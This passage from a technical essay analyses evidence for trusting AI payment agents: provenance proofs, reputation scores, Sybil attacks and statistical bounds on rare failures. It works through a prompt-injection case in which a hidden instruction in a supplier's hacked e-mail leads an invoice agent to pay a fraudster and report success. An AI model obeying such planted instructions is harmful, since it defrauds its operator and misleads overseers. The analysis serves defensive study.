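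This method is hard to apply to language models. Processors round decimals, so a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added, and two honest validators can get slightly different results. Designers either fix the order of every operation or accept differences within a set tolerance. Validators also need the weights and the input, so the company would have to show its e-mail to strangers. No supplier wants each payment delayed by a day, either. An undisputed result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it's possible that nobody checked it.

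### Correct execution of a bad decision

Suppose a fraudster uses a supplier's hacked account to send the invoice agent an e-mail with a hidden instruction, and the agent pays the fraudster. The enclave signs a true statement that the approved software produced the payment, and the cryptographic proof passes. Every validator runs the same model on the same e-mail and gets the same result, so nobody disputes the payment.

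All three methods establish that y = f(θ, x), but none tests whether y does harm. Proving where the input came from wouldn't show this either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes oracles, services that can prove that data came from a particular website, and notes that they can't prove the data is correct. Here the e-mail did come from the supplier's account, so proving its origin wouldn't show whether its contents were correct. Song likewise lists the truth of tool outputs as something FlashProve-Next does not protect.

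Proof of execution can still support safety indirectly. If the company's software includes a fraud filter, an enclave can show that the filter ran on every payment. Someone has to measure separately how many frauds the filter misses.

### What can be bound in the invoice agent

A record binds a part of the agent if any change to that part would make the record no longer match. The invoice agent has at least nine parts to consider.

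| Part | Can a record bind it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Yes | A signed build record, plus an enclave to show that this code is running |
| Libraries and add-ons | Yes | A component list with a hash for each |
| Instructions | Yes | A hash, which doesn't reveal the text |
| Permissions and the $10,000 cap | Partly | A hash fixes the company's settings, but the bank's own limits lie outside them |
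| Model on the company's own servers | Yes | A signed manifest of the weights |
| Model reached through a vendor's interface | Usually not | The company has only a name for it |
| Bank connection and other outside services | Partly | An address and a key, but not the software behind them |
| Order records and the agent's memory | Partly | A hash fixes them at one moment, and they change with every order |
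| Incoming e-mail | Only afterwards | Nobody can hash a message that hasn't arrived |

The hosted model is the most serious gap, since the model makes the decisions. The company's server sends text to the vendor and gets text back, so the company has no weights to hash. Its settings file contains a model name, and the file's hash stays the same when the vendor changes the weights served under that name. The agent can then start to treat invoices differently while keeping the same identity, a valid harness signature and a valid registry entry.

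A developer on the Ethereum forum objected that ERC-8004 doesn't include the language model in an agent's signature, although agents can behave very differently depending on which model they use. The reply was that services for which the model matters should use re-execution or attestation, and that others can rely on reputation. That works for open models but is a poor answer for closed ones, because outsiders can't re-run a model they don't have, and attestation requires the vendor to cooperate.

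Vendors also have reasons to make unannounced changes. Song lists several that save money: a smaller model at busy times, coarser rounding of the weights, a shorter context, a cheaper hidden prompt or less reasoning. If the vendor makes these changes rarely enough, a customer can't detect them from the output text alone. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that a routing service between the customer and the developer could make such changes, or an attacker could alter the text in transit.

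One modest remedy is a signed receipt that gives the model version and the hashes of the input and output. *verifiable ai inference* (2026) likens it to a publisher's code signature and treats it as sufficient for many uses. Song objects that a provider's receipt is only a statement by the party that might be cheating. A receipt would reveal an ordinary update, which the provider has no reason to hide, but it wouldn't reveal a deliberate substitution.

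FlashProve-Next is designed to detect substitution without exposing the vendor's weights or prompts. It checks random samples of the computation, so it has to tolerate some deviation. At its default settings, a vendor could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold for replaced tokens from 50% to 10% makes a proof require about 6.6 times as much computation.

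### Origin and disposition

Suppose the invoice agent runs an open model whose developer has signed and published the weights, training data and code. The developer could also prove that training went as described, although Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of light fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. A relying party would then know exactly where the model came from, but not how often the agent pays a fraudster.

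A correct hash of a language model's training data doesn't show what the model learned from it. An engineer can find the line in an ordinary payment program's source code that decides whether to pay, but a language model has no such line. Training adjusts billions of weights until the model's outputs score well, and its response to an e-mail about "new bank details" depends on all of them together. If the training data included thousands of office e-mails in which staff obey an urgent request from a director, nobody could work out from the hash whether the model had learned to obey any urgent request, only those from directors, or only those for small sums.

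An agent's behaviour depends on its harness as well as its weights. In *HarnessRisk*, GLM-5.2 obeyed planted instructions far more often on some harnesses than on others, but a signed manifest for the model would have been the same on all of them.

Knowing an agent's origin lets a relying party rule out a model from a developer it distrusts, or a version that researchers have found to contain a back door. But to estimate the rate p in a safety claim, someone has to run the agent and count its failures.

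That count also depends on provenance. The certifier who tested the invoice agent in March saw it pay one forged invoice. If the certificate lists the hashes of the harness, instructions and model, a relying party can compare them with those of the agent in use today. Without those hashes, a vendor could submit a careful agent for testing and sell a cheaper one under the same name. Cryptographic proofs can extend this check to models whose weights are secret. Xia and colleagues describe a system in which a developer proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. One 512-token check of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds. If the invoice agent uses a hosted model with no such commitment, the March result applies only to the model the vendor was serving at the time.

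## Endorsements and reputation scores

A relying party that can't test an agent can ask others who have dealt with it. Suppliers could rate how the invoice agent treated them, and a registry could turn their ratings into a reputation score. The score is useful evidence if the ratings come from parties that have actually dealt with the agent and could notice the harm the relying party worries about.

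### From ratings to a score

Suppose 20 suppliers have rated the invoice agent between 0 and 100, and the mean rating is 80. ERC-8004's reputation registry computes this kind of mean, using the reviewers and tags that the relying party chooses. Tags are short labels for what a rating measures, such as "uptime". Two relying parties that choose differently can get different scores for the same agent.

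Every rating moves the mean, and an extreme one can move it a long way. To shift the mean of n ratings from m to a target τ, an attacker needs a single rating of

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The registry accepts ratings up to 10³⁸, positive or negative. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One more rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that mean to zero.

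The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. One extreme rating hardly affects it, and an attacker has to supply about half of all the ratings to control it completely.

The mean and the median give every rating the same weight. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, instead weight each rating by the rater's reputation. They designed the method in 2003 for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off fake files as real ones.

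1. **Local trust.** Each participant i subtracts its bad dealings with participant j from its good ones, which gives sᵢⱼ.
2. **Equal budgets.** Participant i sets negative results to zero and divides the rest by their total, so the trust it hands out always adds up to 1. The result is cᵢⱼ. Nobody can gain influence by giving enormous ratings.
3. **Weighting.** The score of j is the trust it receives, weighted by the scores of those who give it, plus a share reserved for a few participants whom the designers trust from the start:

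   tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼtᵢ + a pⱼ

Here a is a constant between 0 and 1. The value of pⱼ is zero for everyone outside the pre-trusted group, and the values inside it add up to 1. Each new set of scores changes the weights, so the calculation repeats until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, this took fewer than ten rounds.

*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives the same formula for social networks.

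The pre-trusted group protects the scores against a ring of accounts that praise only each other. If nobody outside the ring trusts any of its members, they all score zero. If outsiders pass an amount of trust L to the ring in each round, the formula implies that the ring's combined score is L(1 − a)/a. With a at 0.1 and L at 1% of all trust, the ring ends up with 9%. This score doesn't depend on the number of accounts in the ring, so an attacker gains nothing by creating more.

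Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which dishonest participants who didn't know each other made up as much as 70% of the total. With EigenTrust, only about 10% of downloads were fake or faulty, mostly because of honest participants' mistakes. The method assumes that participants who provide good files also rate others honestly. Its scores are also only relative, so they can show that one agent has a better reputation than another, but not whether either is good. They therefore can't be converted into the rate p of a safety claim.

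### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet before anyone can rely on it. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile raters must not be able to move the score at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction with the agent. Manipulating the score must cost more than it can earn. As of May 2026, ERC-8004's feedback met none of these conditions.

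Scores can't be reliably compared because the standard lets reviewers record any number under any tag. Some tags hold ratings out of 100, others hold ratings out of 5, and others use 1 or 0 for yes or no. On Base, 732 records contain an agent's revenue. A single tag can also mix scales. Half of the 19 Ethereum ratings under the tag "review" are 4 or less, and a quarter are 86 or more. If the invoice agent had a five-star rating, 100% uptime and $1,600 in revenue, averaging them would give a meaningless score of 568.

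A comparison across blockchains also suggests that the scores don't measure a lasting quality of the agent. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents that claimed to be registered on both BSC and Base and had ratings on each. Nearly all scored 90 to 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and there was no significant correlation between the two sets of scores.

Limiting ratings to a fixed range would rule out the single extreme rating, but an attacker could still post many ratings at the maximum. Suppose n honest ratings have a mean of m, and the attacker adds k ratings at the ceiling, v_max. The new mean reaches the threshold τ when

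(nm + k·v_max) / (n + k) = τ

Solving for k gives

k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ)

rounded up to a whole number. For the invoice agent's 20 ratings with a mean of 80, a threshold of 90 and a ceiling of 100, k is 20 × 10 / 10, or 20 false ratings. The median fee for posting one was $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base, so the attack would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum and 5 cents on Base. A stricter threshold of 95 would raise k to 60 and the Ethereum cost to $3.30.

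Most real agents have fewer ratings and need fewer new ones to raise their scores. Among ratings that appear to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed one more perfect rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

Very little of the feedback includes evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On Ethereum, 98.7% of it had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, as did 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Reviewers may have used the agents without documenting it, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of transfer that agents' usual payment system, x402, relies on. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way. But about 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so it is hard to see what their reviewers could have used.

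The attack is also cheap compared with the money at stake. Among the agents on Base to which Xiong and colleagues could trace payments, the median agent had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one false rating. These are tiny sums, and the comparison counts an agent's whole revenue as the attacker's possible gain. In the invoice agent's business, a false supplier that used a good score to win one $10,000 payment would recover the $1.10 about 9,000 times over.

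### How many reviewers are genuine

ERC-8004 prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can open another account and post the rating from there. Accounts that appear to belong to independent people or agents but are run by one party are called Sybil identities. Every transaction on these blockchains requires a fee, so a new account usually needs funds from an existing one before it can post anything. Xiong and colleagues therefore looked for Sybil identities by tracing each reviewer to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They treated reviewers that traced back to the same account, even reviewers on different blockchains, as part of one possible campaign.

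| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Share of reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The test can flag honest reviewers. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and a large exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) but don't mention excluding exchanges. A company that funds accounts for ten employees would also look like one person with ten accounts.

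This doubt matters most on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there posted fewer than three ratings on average, while the others posted about 11. Either throwaway accounts or occasional customers who use the same exchange could produce that pattern.

It matters much less on BSC. There, 20 reviewers with the same funder posted 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the feedback on that blockchain. Of those ratings, 73% were exactly 70, and 6,295 were posted in the group's busiest 24 hours. Unrelated users of the same exchange wouldn't produce that pattern.

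The funding test can also miss Sybil identities because it leaves out smart contracts. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a perfect score of 100. Only one of the 80 made any further transactions. The researchers had to find this group separately, by tracing the contract's funding transactions back to the account that operated it.

Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged part lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the accounts that left flagged feedback may belong to automated services that rate thousands of agents without trying to promote any. Even so, a relying party that sees 20 ratings can't assume they came from 20 customers.

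### Testing the remedies

Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard, and each would stop some attacks on the invoice agent's score.

**Typed values.** The registry would specify each tag's unit, its permitted range and whether a higher number is better. It would reject numbers outside the range and average ratings only within the same tag. This would make ratings comparable and block the rating of −155,000. It wouldn't stop 20 false ratings of 100, because they are within the range.

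A median also protects against a single extreme rating, but it doesn't make the larger attack harder. If all 20 honest ratings are below 90, the attacker needs 20 perfect ratings to lift the median to 90, the same number as for the mean. Limiting each reviewer's influence would help against reviewers like the one on Base who rated one agent 1,181 times, but an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

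**Proof of payment.** The current standard lets reviewers attach a payment proof but doesn't check it. On Base, the funding test flagged 92.6% of the feedback with a declared proof, the same share as for feedback without any evidence. The registry could check that the reviewer had paid the rated agent before posting, but an attacker who controls both accounts would get the payment back and lose only the fees. The check could also reject honest customers. In 668 of 669 Base records with an x402 payment reference, the money went to an escrow account that many agents share, so the payment doesn't show which agent earned it.

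**Stakes.** Reviewers would put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputed their rating. If a $10,000 fraud needs 20 false ratings, and half of those lead to a lost deposit, each deposit must exceed $1,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Few honest suppliers would tie up that much money to leave a review. Someone would also have to decide which ratings are false, and a vendor might dispute every bad one.

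With a **cap per funder**, the registry would group reviewers by the source of their money and limit each group's influence. Unlike a cap per account, this would stop an attacker from getting around the limit by funding 20 accounts from one source. But an attacker can still withdraw money from several exchanges, and thousands of honest customers of one exchange might have to share a single vote.

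Such defences keep running into trouble for a theoretical reason. Traupman describes a proof that every symmetric reputation system is open to Sybil attack. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on the accounts' names. An attacker can then copy the whole pattern with invented accounts, and the system has no basis for preferring the original. An asymmetric system starts from particular participants, as EigenTrust does with its pre-trusted group. According to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that some asymmetric systems are immune to Sybil attacks.

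### Limiting the loss instead of the score

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) takes the asymmetric approach further. Its system decides whether one agent may pay another a particular amount, instead of giving each agent a public score.

Each agent expresses its trust in others as an amount of money. If a buyer trusts a software supplier for $500 and that supplier trusts a translation agent for $300, the buyer can pay the translation agent up to $300 along this path, and more if other paths exist. The payment reserves trust equal to its amount on every link it uses, and no other payment can use that trust until the buyer reports on the service. A good report frees the reserved trust and adds a direct link from buyer to seller worth the amount paid. A neutral report only frees the trust, and a bad one destroys it.

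Any path from an honest buyer to a group of fraudsters has to use a link from an honest agent to a member of the group. If these links add up to $20,000, honest agents can have no more than $20,000 at risk with the whole group at any one time:

F ≤ C

where F is the possible loss and C is the total trust that honest agents extend to the group. The fraudsters can invent 10,000 members and declare unlimited trust in each other without changing C. Zhang, Luo and Kate tested this with up to 10,000 Sybil identities. Possible losses stayed within C, while two simple rules based on the number or value of good reports would have allowed payments of 10,000 times C.

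The bound would help the invoice agent in some cases. If the agent followed a hidden instruction to pay an unknown account, and no path of trust led to that account, the system would refuse the payment. But it would allow a payment to a trusted supplier whose account a fraudster had taken over. The agent might also obey an instruction to report that all went well, which would increase the fraudster's limit for next time.

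F is the possible loss at one moment, but losses can add up over time. A fraudster can do $10,000 worth of good work, earn $10,000 of new trust and then cheat. If buyers don't notice a problem before the reporting deadline, AgentValve treats their silence as a neutral report and restores the trust, so the fraudster can use it again.

The cost is modest, at about $0.04 to $0.21 for a payment over a direct link, or $80 to $420 a day for the invoice agent's 2,000 payments. A more immediate problem is that too few agents trust each other yet. Zhang, Luo and Kate built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments on it. The system approved at most 50. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't contain enough trust under any settings. In larger and denser artificial networks, the system approved nearly all payments when it could split each one over two paths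 of up to ten links.

### What honest ratings leave out

Even if every rating is honest and comes from a real supplier, it can only reflect what suppliers see. They know whether the invoice agent paid them the right amount on time, but not whether it forwarded one supplier's prices to another, or tried to pay a fraudster and was stopped by the bank's limit. A blocked payment like that is important evidence about the agent's safety, but it gives no customer a reason to complain. The company that runs the agent could find both events in its logs, but ERC-8004 doesn't let owners rate their own agents.

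Customers who do see a problem may keep quiet. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, mention that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave bad reviews when a seller deserved them, apparently because users feared getting one in return. In another case, a seller who had made a mistake sent the buyer a cheque for more than the purchase price and asked for no negative comment. The ratings can therefore all be truthful but still omit some of the worst experiences.

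Ratings also reflect only the jobs that customers gave the agent, so they may not predict how it performs under other operating conditions. If the invoice agent earned its score on $50 invoices from long-standing suppliers, it may do worse on $9,000 invoices from new suppliers, partly because larger payments attract more capable fraudsters. The score is also tied to the agent's name, so it stays the same when the operator replaces the model.

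A dishonest operator can take advantage of this by behaving well on small jobs first. Kamvar and colleagues included two versions of this strategy among the attacks they planned to simulate. In one, dishonest participants supply some real files so that honest ones will trust them. In the other, one group earns accurate high ratings by supplying only real files, then uses its reputation to recommend a second group that supplies only fakes.

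An average score also hides how serious a failure was. If 999 suppliers rate an agent 100 and one rates it 0 because it sent that supplier's $10,000 to a criminal, the mean is 99.9. Even a perfect record may be too short to show much about rare failures.

### Bad agents under new names

A poor reputation harms an agent only as long as the agent keeps its name. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and drove her away, she joined other groups with new stories. An agent's operator can escape a bad reputation in the same way by registering a new identity for a transaction fee.

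Friedman and Resnick studied the problem with a mathematical model. In each round, the model pairs players at random, and each one either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the past behaviour of any name. After each round, some players leave and new ones arrive.

Cooperation can last if names are permanent. Players cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who has behaved properly, and they punish a cheat in the next round. As long as no more than half of the players leave each round, a cheat gains 1 now but can expect to lose at least as much later. When players can change names freely, this strategy fails because a player can cheat for a payoff of 2, take a new name, gain others' cooperation as a newcomer and cheat again.

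One way to restore cooperation is for established players to treat every new name badly for a while, so that a cheat loses more by starting again than it gained by cheating. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that this harm is largely unavoidable. When there are many players and a small share of them are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting all newcomers.

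New payment agents might serve a probation period with low payment limits. Suppose probation lasts six months and an established agent earns its operator $500 a month more than a new one. Starting over under a new name would then cost the operator $3,000 in lost income, which is enough to deter a $1,000 theft but not a $10,000 one. Longer probation would deter larger thefts but also keep more honest agents out of the market.

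Some systems can give newcomers more chances because a bad choice does little harm. In their simulations, Kamvar and colleagues gave participants with a score of zero a 10% chance of being chosen for each download, so that they could build up a record. A fake file wastes a few minutes, and the user can try another source. A company would be very unlikely to send 10% of its payments to unknown accounts to help them build a record.

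Friedman and Resnick discuss two alternatives. One is an entry fee, which makes every new name expensive but shuts out honest participants who expect to earn little. The other is an identifier that an issuer gives each person only once per community, and encryption keeps it separate from the person's real name. Banned users can't return, and members of an AIDS support group, for example, can take part without revealing who they are.

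This is harder to apply to agents, because one operator may have good reasons to run hundreds of them. The identifier would have to belong to the operator, and a bad record would count against all of the operator's agents. An operator could still set up a new company to get another identifier, unless the issuer checked who owned the company.

### Endorsements by known organisations

Fake accounts are much less of a problem when a known organisation vouches for an agent, because a relying party can check the organisation's signature and may already know its name. The strength of the endorsement then depends on what the organisation examined and what it would lose by being wrong.

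Suppose a wholesalers' trade association endorses the invoice agent. It may have checked only that the vendor is a real company and has paid its membership fee, which adds little to an identity record. It may have asked five members to use the agent for three months, which shows how well the agent served those members in their own conditions. Or it may have sent the agent forged invoices and counted how many the agent paid. Only this last test provides direct evidence about a claim concerning payments to fraudsters, and only for the configuration the association tested.

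An endorsement's value also depends on how selective the organisation is. Suppose half of all invoice agents meet a certain safety claim. If an association endorses 95% of the agents that meet it and 90% of those that don't, an endorsed agent has a 51% chance of meeting the claim, barely higher than the 50% chance for any invoice agent. If the figures are 60% and 5%, the chance is 92%. A relying party can't work this out from the endorsement alone, because it also needs to know how many unsafe agents the association turned away.

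Several endorsements may also rest on the same evidence. If a bank and a software marketplace both endorse the invoice agent because of the association's three-month trial, a relying party sees three signatures that all depend on that trial.

The systems that resist Sybil attacks also depend on endorsers. EigenTrust needs its pre-trusted participants to be honest, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that even one who belongs to a malicious group would compromise the quality of the scores. In AgentValve, a few trusted agents called TrustRoots give new sellers their first links. A TrustRoot can do this automatically for any seller that pays a fee, without examining the seller, so the link gives no information about the seller's conduct. But the fee is non-refundable and equal to the trust it buys, so a fraudster who wants $1,000 of trust must first pay $1,000.

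An endorser with money at stake has a reason to examine an agent closely. If an association collects fees from the vendor and loses nothing when the agent fails, it gains by endorsing as many agents as it can, at least until the public notices. But if a bank promises to refund suppliers up to $50,000 and sees a 10% chance of having to pay the full amount, its expected loss is $5,000, and it can justify spending up to that much to find out whether the agent is safe. The promise also protects suppliers if the bank is wrong, although a refund can't undo some harms, such as a leaked e-mail.

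## How much a clean record says about rare failures

An agent with a clean record may be safe, or it may be unsafe and not have failed yet. No test can rule out the second possibility, but a short calculation gives a likely upper bound on the agent's failure rate. For rare failures, a useful bound requires far more trials than most people expect.

### The bound after n clean trials

Suppose the invoice agent has the same probability p of paying a fraudster on every payment, and that payments are independent of each other. It gets through one payment safely with probability 1 − p, and through n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

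(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At 2,000 payments a day, the bound works out as follows.

| Clean payments | Time to make them | Upper bound on the rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Half a day | 1 in 300 | 6.7 a day |
| 5,000 | 2.5 days | 1 in 1,667 | 1.2 a day |
| 180,000 | 90 days | 1 in 60,000 | 1 a month |
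| 300,000 | 150 days | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 50 days |
| 3 million | 4 years | 1 in a million | 1 every 500 days |

The sample claim was that this agent sends at most one payment in 100,000 to a fraudster over 90 days. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 300,000 payments with none going to a fraudster, but the agent makes only 180,000 in that time. Even a 90-day record with no failures would therefore not be enough to support the claim at that confidence level.

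The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, an agent would complete 5,000 payments without a failure less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate, which may well be zero.

If one trial fails, the tester looks for the rate at which zero or one failure would have a 5% chance:

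(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 4.74/n

In the March test, the agent paid one of 200 forged invoices. That is 0.5% of them, but the bound is about 2.4%.

### How agents break the assumptions

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, the agent doesn't change, someone notices every failure, and nobody chooses inputs to cause failures. Each of these assumptions can be false for the invoice agent.

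Forgeries made up 4% of the certifier's invoices in March. If they make up 0.1% of the company's real invoices, the agent receives two a day and could pay one about every three weeks while staying within a bound of 2.4%. If a gang targets the company and the share rises to 10%, the agent could pay almost five a day within the same bound. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

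Invoices also resemble each other. Suppose the 5,000 clean payments went to 100 suppliers, and each supplier used one template for all 50 of its invoices. For a fault that depends on the template, the test contains only 100 trials, so up to 3% of templates could still cause a failure. The agent's memory also links payments, because an e-mail it stored on Monday can affect what it pays on Friday.

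If the vendor replaces the model after the first 4,000 payments, only the last 1,000 come from the current agent, and the upper bound rises from 1.2 failures a day to 6. The same applies to repairs. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make a program. They think the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

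A payment to a fraudster looks like any other until the real supplier asks for its money, perhaps two months later. If the company notices only a fraction d of failures, an apparently clean record limits d × p, not p, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 3/(dn)

If only a quarter of failures are detected (d = 0.25), 5,000 payments with no detected failures are still consistent with up to 4.8 failures a day. For leaked e-mail, d may be close to zero, because the victim may never find out.

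The assumption about opponents is the most serious problem. The rate p is an average over the e-mails the agent receives, but a fraudster chooses e-mails to make the agent fail. Suppose one wording in a million fools the agent. A fraudster who buys the same product can try wordings in private until one works, then send that one every time. In Lee and colleagues' chemistry tests, GPT-6-Luna showed a similar gap between plain requests and ones that an attacker kept rewording. A clean record on ordinary e-mail therefore gives no bound on failures under attack.

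Most of these problems make the true bound higher than 3/n. The formula is still a good check on exaggerated claims, because it gives the strongest claim that a clean record could support. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, defends such idealised calculations for this reason. If a vendor claims a failure rate of one in a million after 5,000 clean payments, the formula gives a bound 600 times higher than that, even if all its assumptions hold.

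### Copies that fail together

A vendor with 1,000 customers can fairly add up their records to measure ordinary mistakes on unrelated invoices, provided every customer runs the same configuration. Adding up the records is less justified for deceptive e-mails. Identical copies have the same weights, instructions and harness code, so an e-mail that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

Together the 1,000 copies make 2 million payments a day. Suppose that about once every 50 days a fraudster finds an e-mail that works and sends it to every customer at once. Nothing goes wrong for 49 days, and on the fiftieth the copies make 1,000 payments to the fraudster, worth up to $10 million. The average failure rate is 1 in 100,000. On the evening before the attack, the vendor has a record of 98 million clean payments. For that record, 3/n gives a bound of about 1 in 33 million, which is more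 than 300 times too low.

The independent trials are days, so counting payments is a mistake, and adding customers doesn't tighten the bound on the chance of a mass failure. Forty-nine days without a mass failure give an upper bound of about 6% a day, which is consistent with the true figure of 2%.

A company might instead have a different model check each payment. This helps, but probably less than it would if the two models failed independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, where each program fails on one input in a million. If the failures are independent and the programs run once a second, the chance of a wrong vote within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures coincide, it could be as high as about 1 in 100. To rule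 that out, engineers would have to measure how often two programs fail together, an event as rare as the system failure they set out to measure.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why even programs written by separate teams are likely to share some failures. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. For invoices, the hard inputs are the best forgeries, and both models would see them.

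### The limits of testing

Both papers were written with systems such as flight controls in mind. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, take a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers with one system would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 systems running in parallel, they would wait 114 years.

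Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking how long a program will keep working. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for a time t₀ without failure will run for a further time t with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of doubling a clean run is therefore always 50%. After 5,000 clean payments, the invoice agent would have less than a 3% chance of getting through the next 180,000 without a failure. The result is harsh because the formula treats every failure rate as equally plausible at the start, however carefully engineers built the agent.

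Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Common faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

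The invoice agent's targets are much easier to meet. One agent makes 3 million payments in about four years, and 1,000 copies make them in a day and a half. For agents like this one, getting enough trials is often easier than satisfying the assumptions, because running more copies doesn't make the payments independent or representative of the next attack.

One way around the limit is to avoid needing such a low failure rate from the agent. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate protection. For the invoice agent, the bank could provide that protection by enforcing payment limits and a list of approved accounts, whatever the agent requests.

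### Counting what is known before the test

The 3/n bound uses only the trial results. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that engineers usually have good reasons to expect a system to be safe before they test it in the real world. They use Bayes' theorem to combine that prior belief with the test results.

The difficulty is that a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so much detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design target ε. Many sets of probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. For a claimed rate p and a clean run of n trials, the confidence in the claim is then at least

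θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The first term represents an agent that barely meets its design target, and the last represents one that falls just short of the claim. Each clean trial shrinks the last term faster than the first, so confidence in the claim rises.

Suppose the claim is that the invoice agent fails at most once in 100,000 payments, and the design target is 100 times stricter, at 1 in 10 million. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the target needs about 75,000 clean payments (38 days) instead of 300,000 to reach 95% confidence in the claim. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs about 520,000, because the method makes the most pessimistic assumption about the other 90%.

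The starting confidence matters so much that at 95% the formula requires no trials. An assessor therefore needs evidence for θ, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the invoice agent, this might be a short program that blocks any account the company hasn't confirmed by telephone. A vendor's past success is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula in which a method that has succeeded in all n earlier projects has an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding in the next. Reaching 90% would take eight comparable agents, each shown to have met the target.

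The advantage can also disappear after a failure, because a failure is much more likely to come from a system that missed its target than from one that met it. In one of Zhao and colleagues' car examples, a single death raises the required distance to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

An update can mean gathering much of the evidence again. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in this example to support a claim about its safety, and its maker then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did. It can need more because the strong evidence about the design target applied to the old version, and the assessor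 has only a weaker belief about how the new one compares.

### What Waymo's miles established

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

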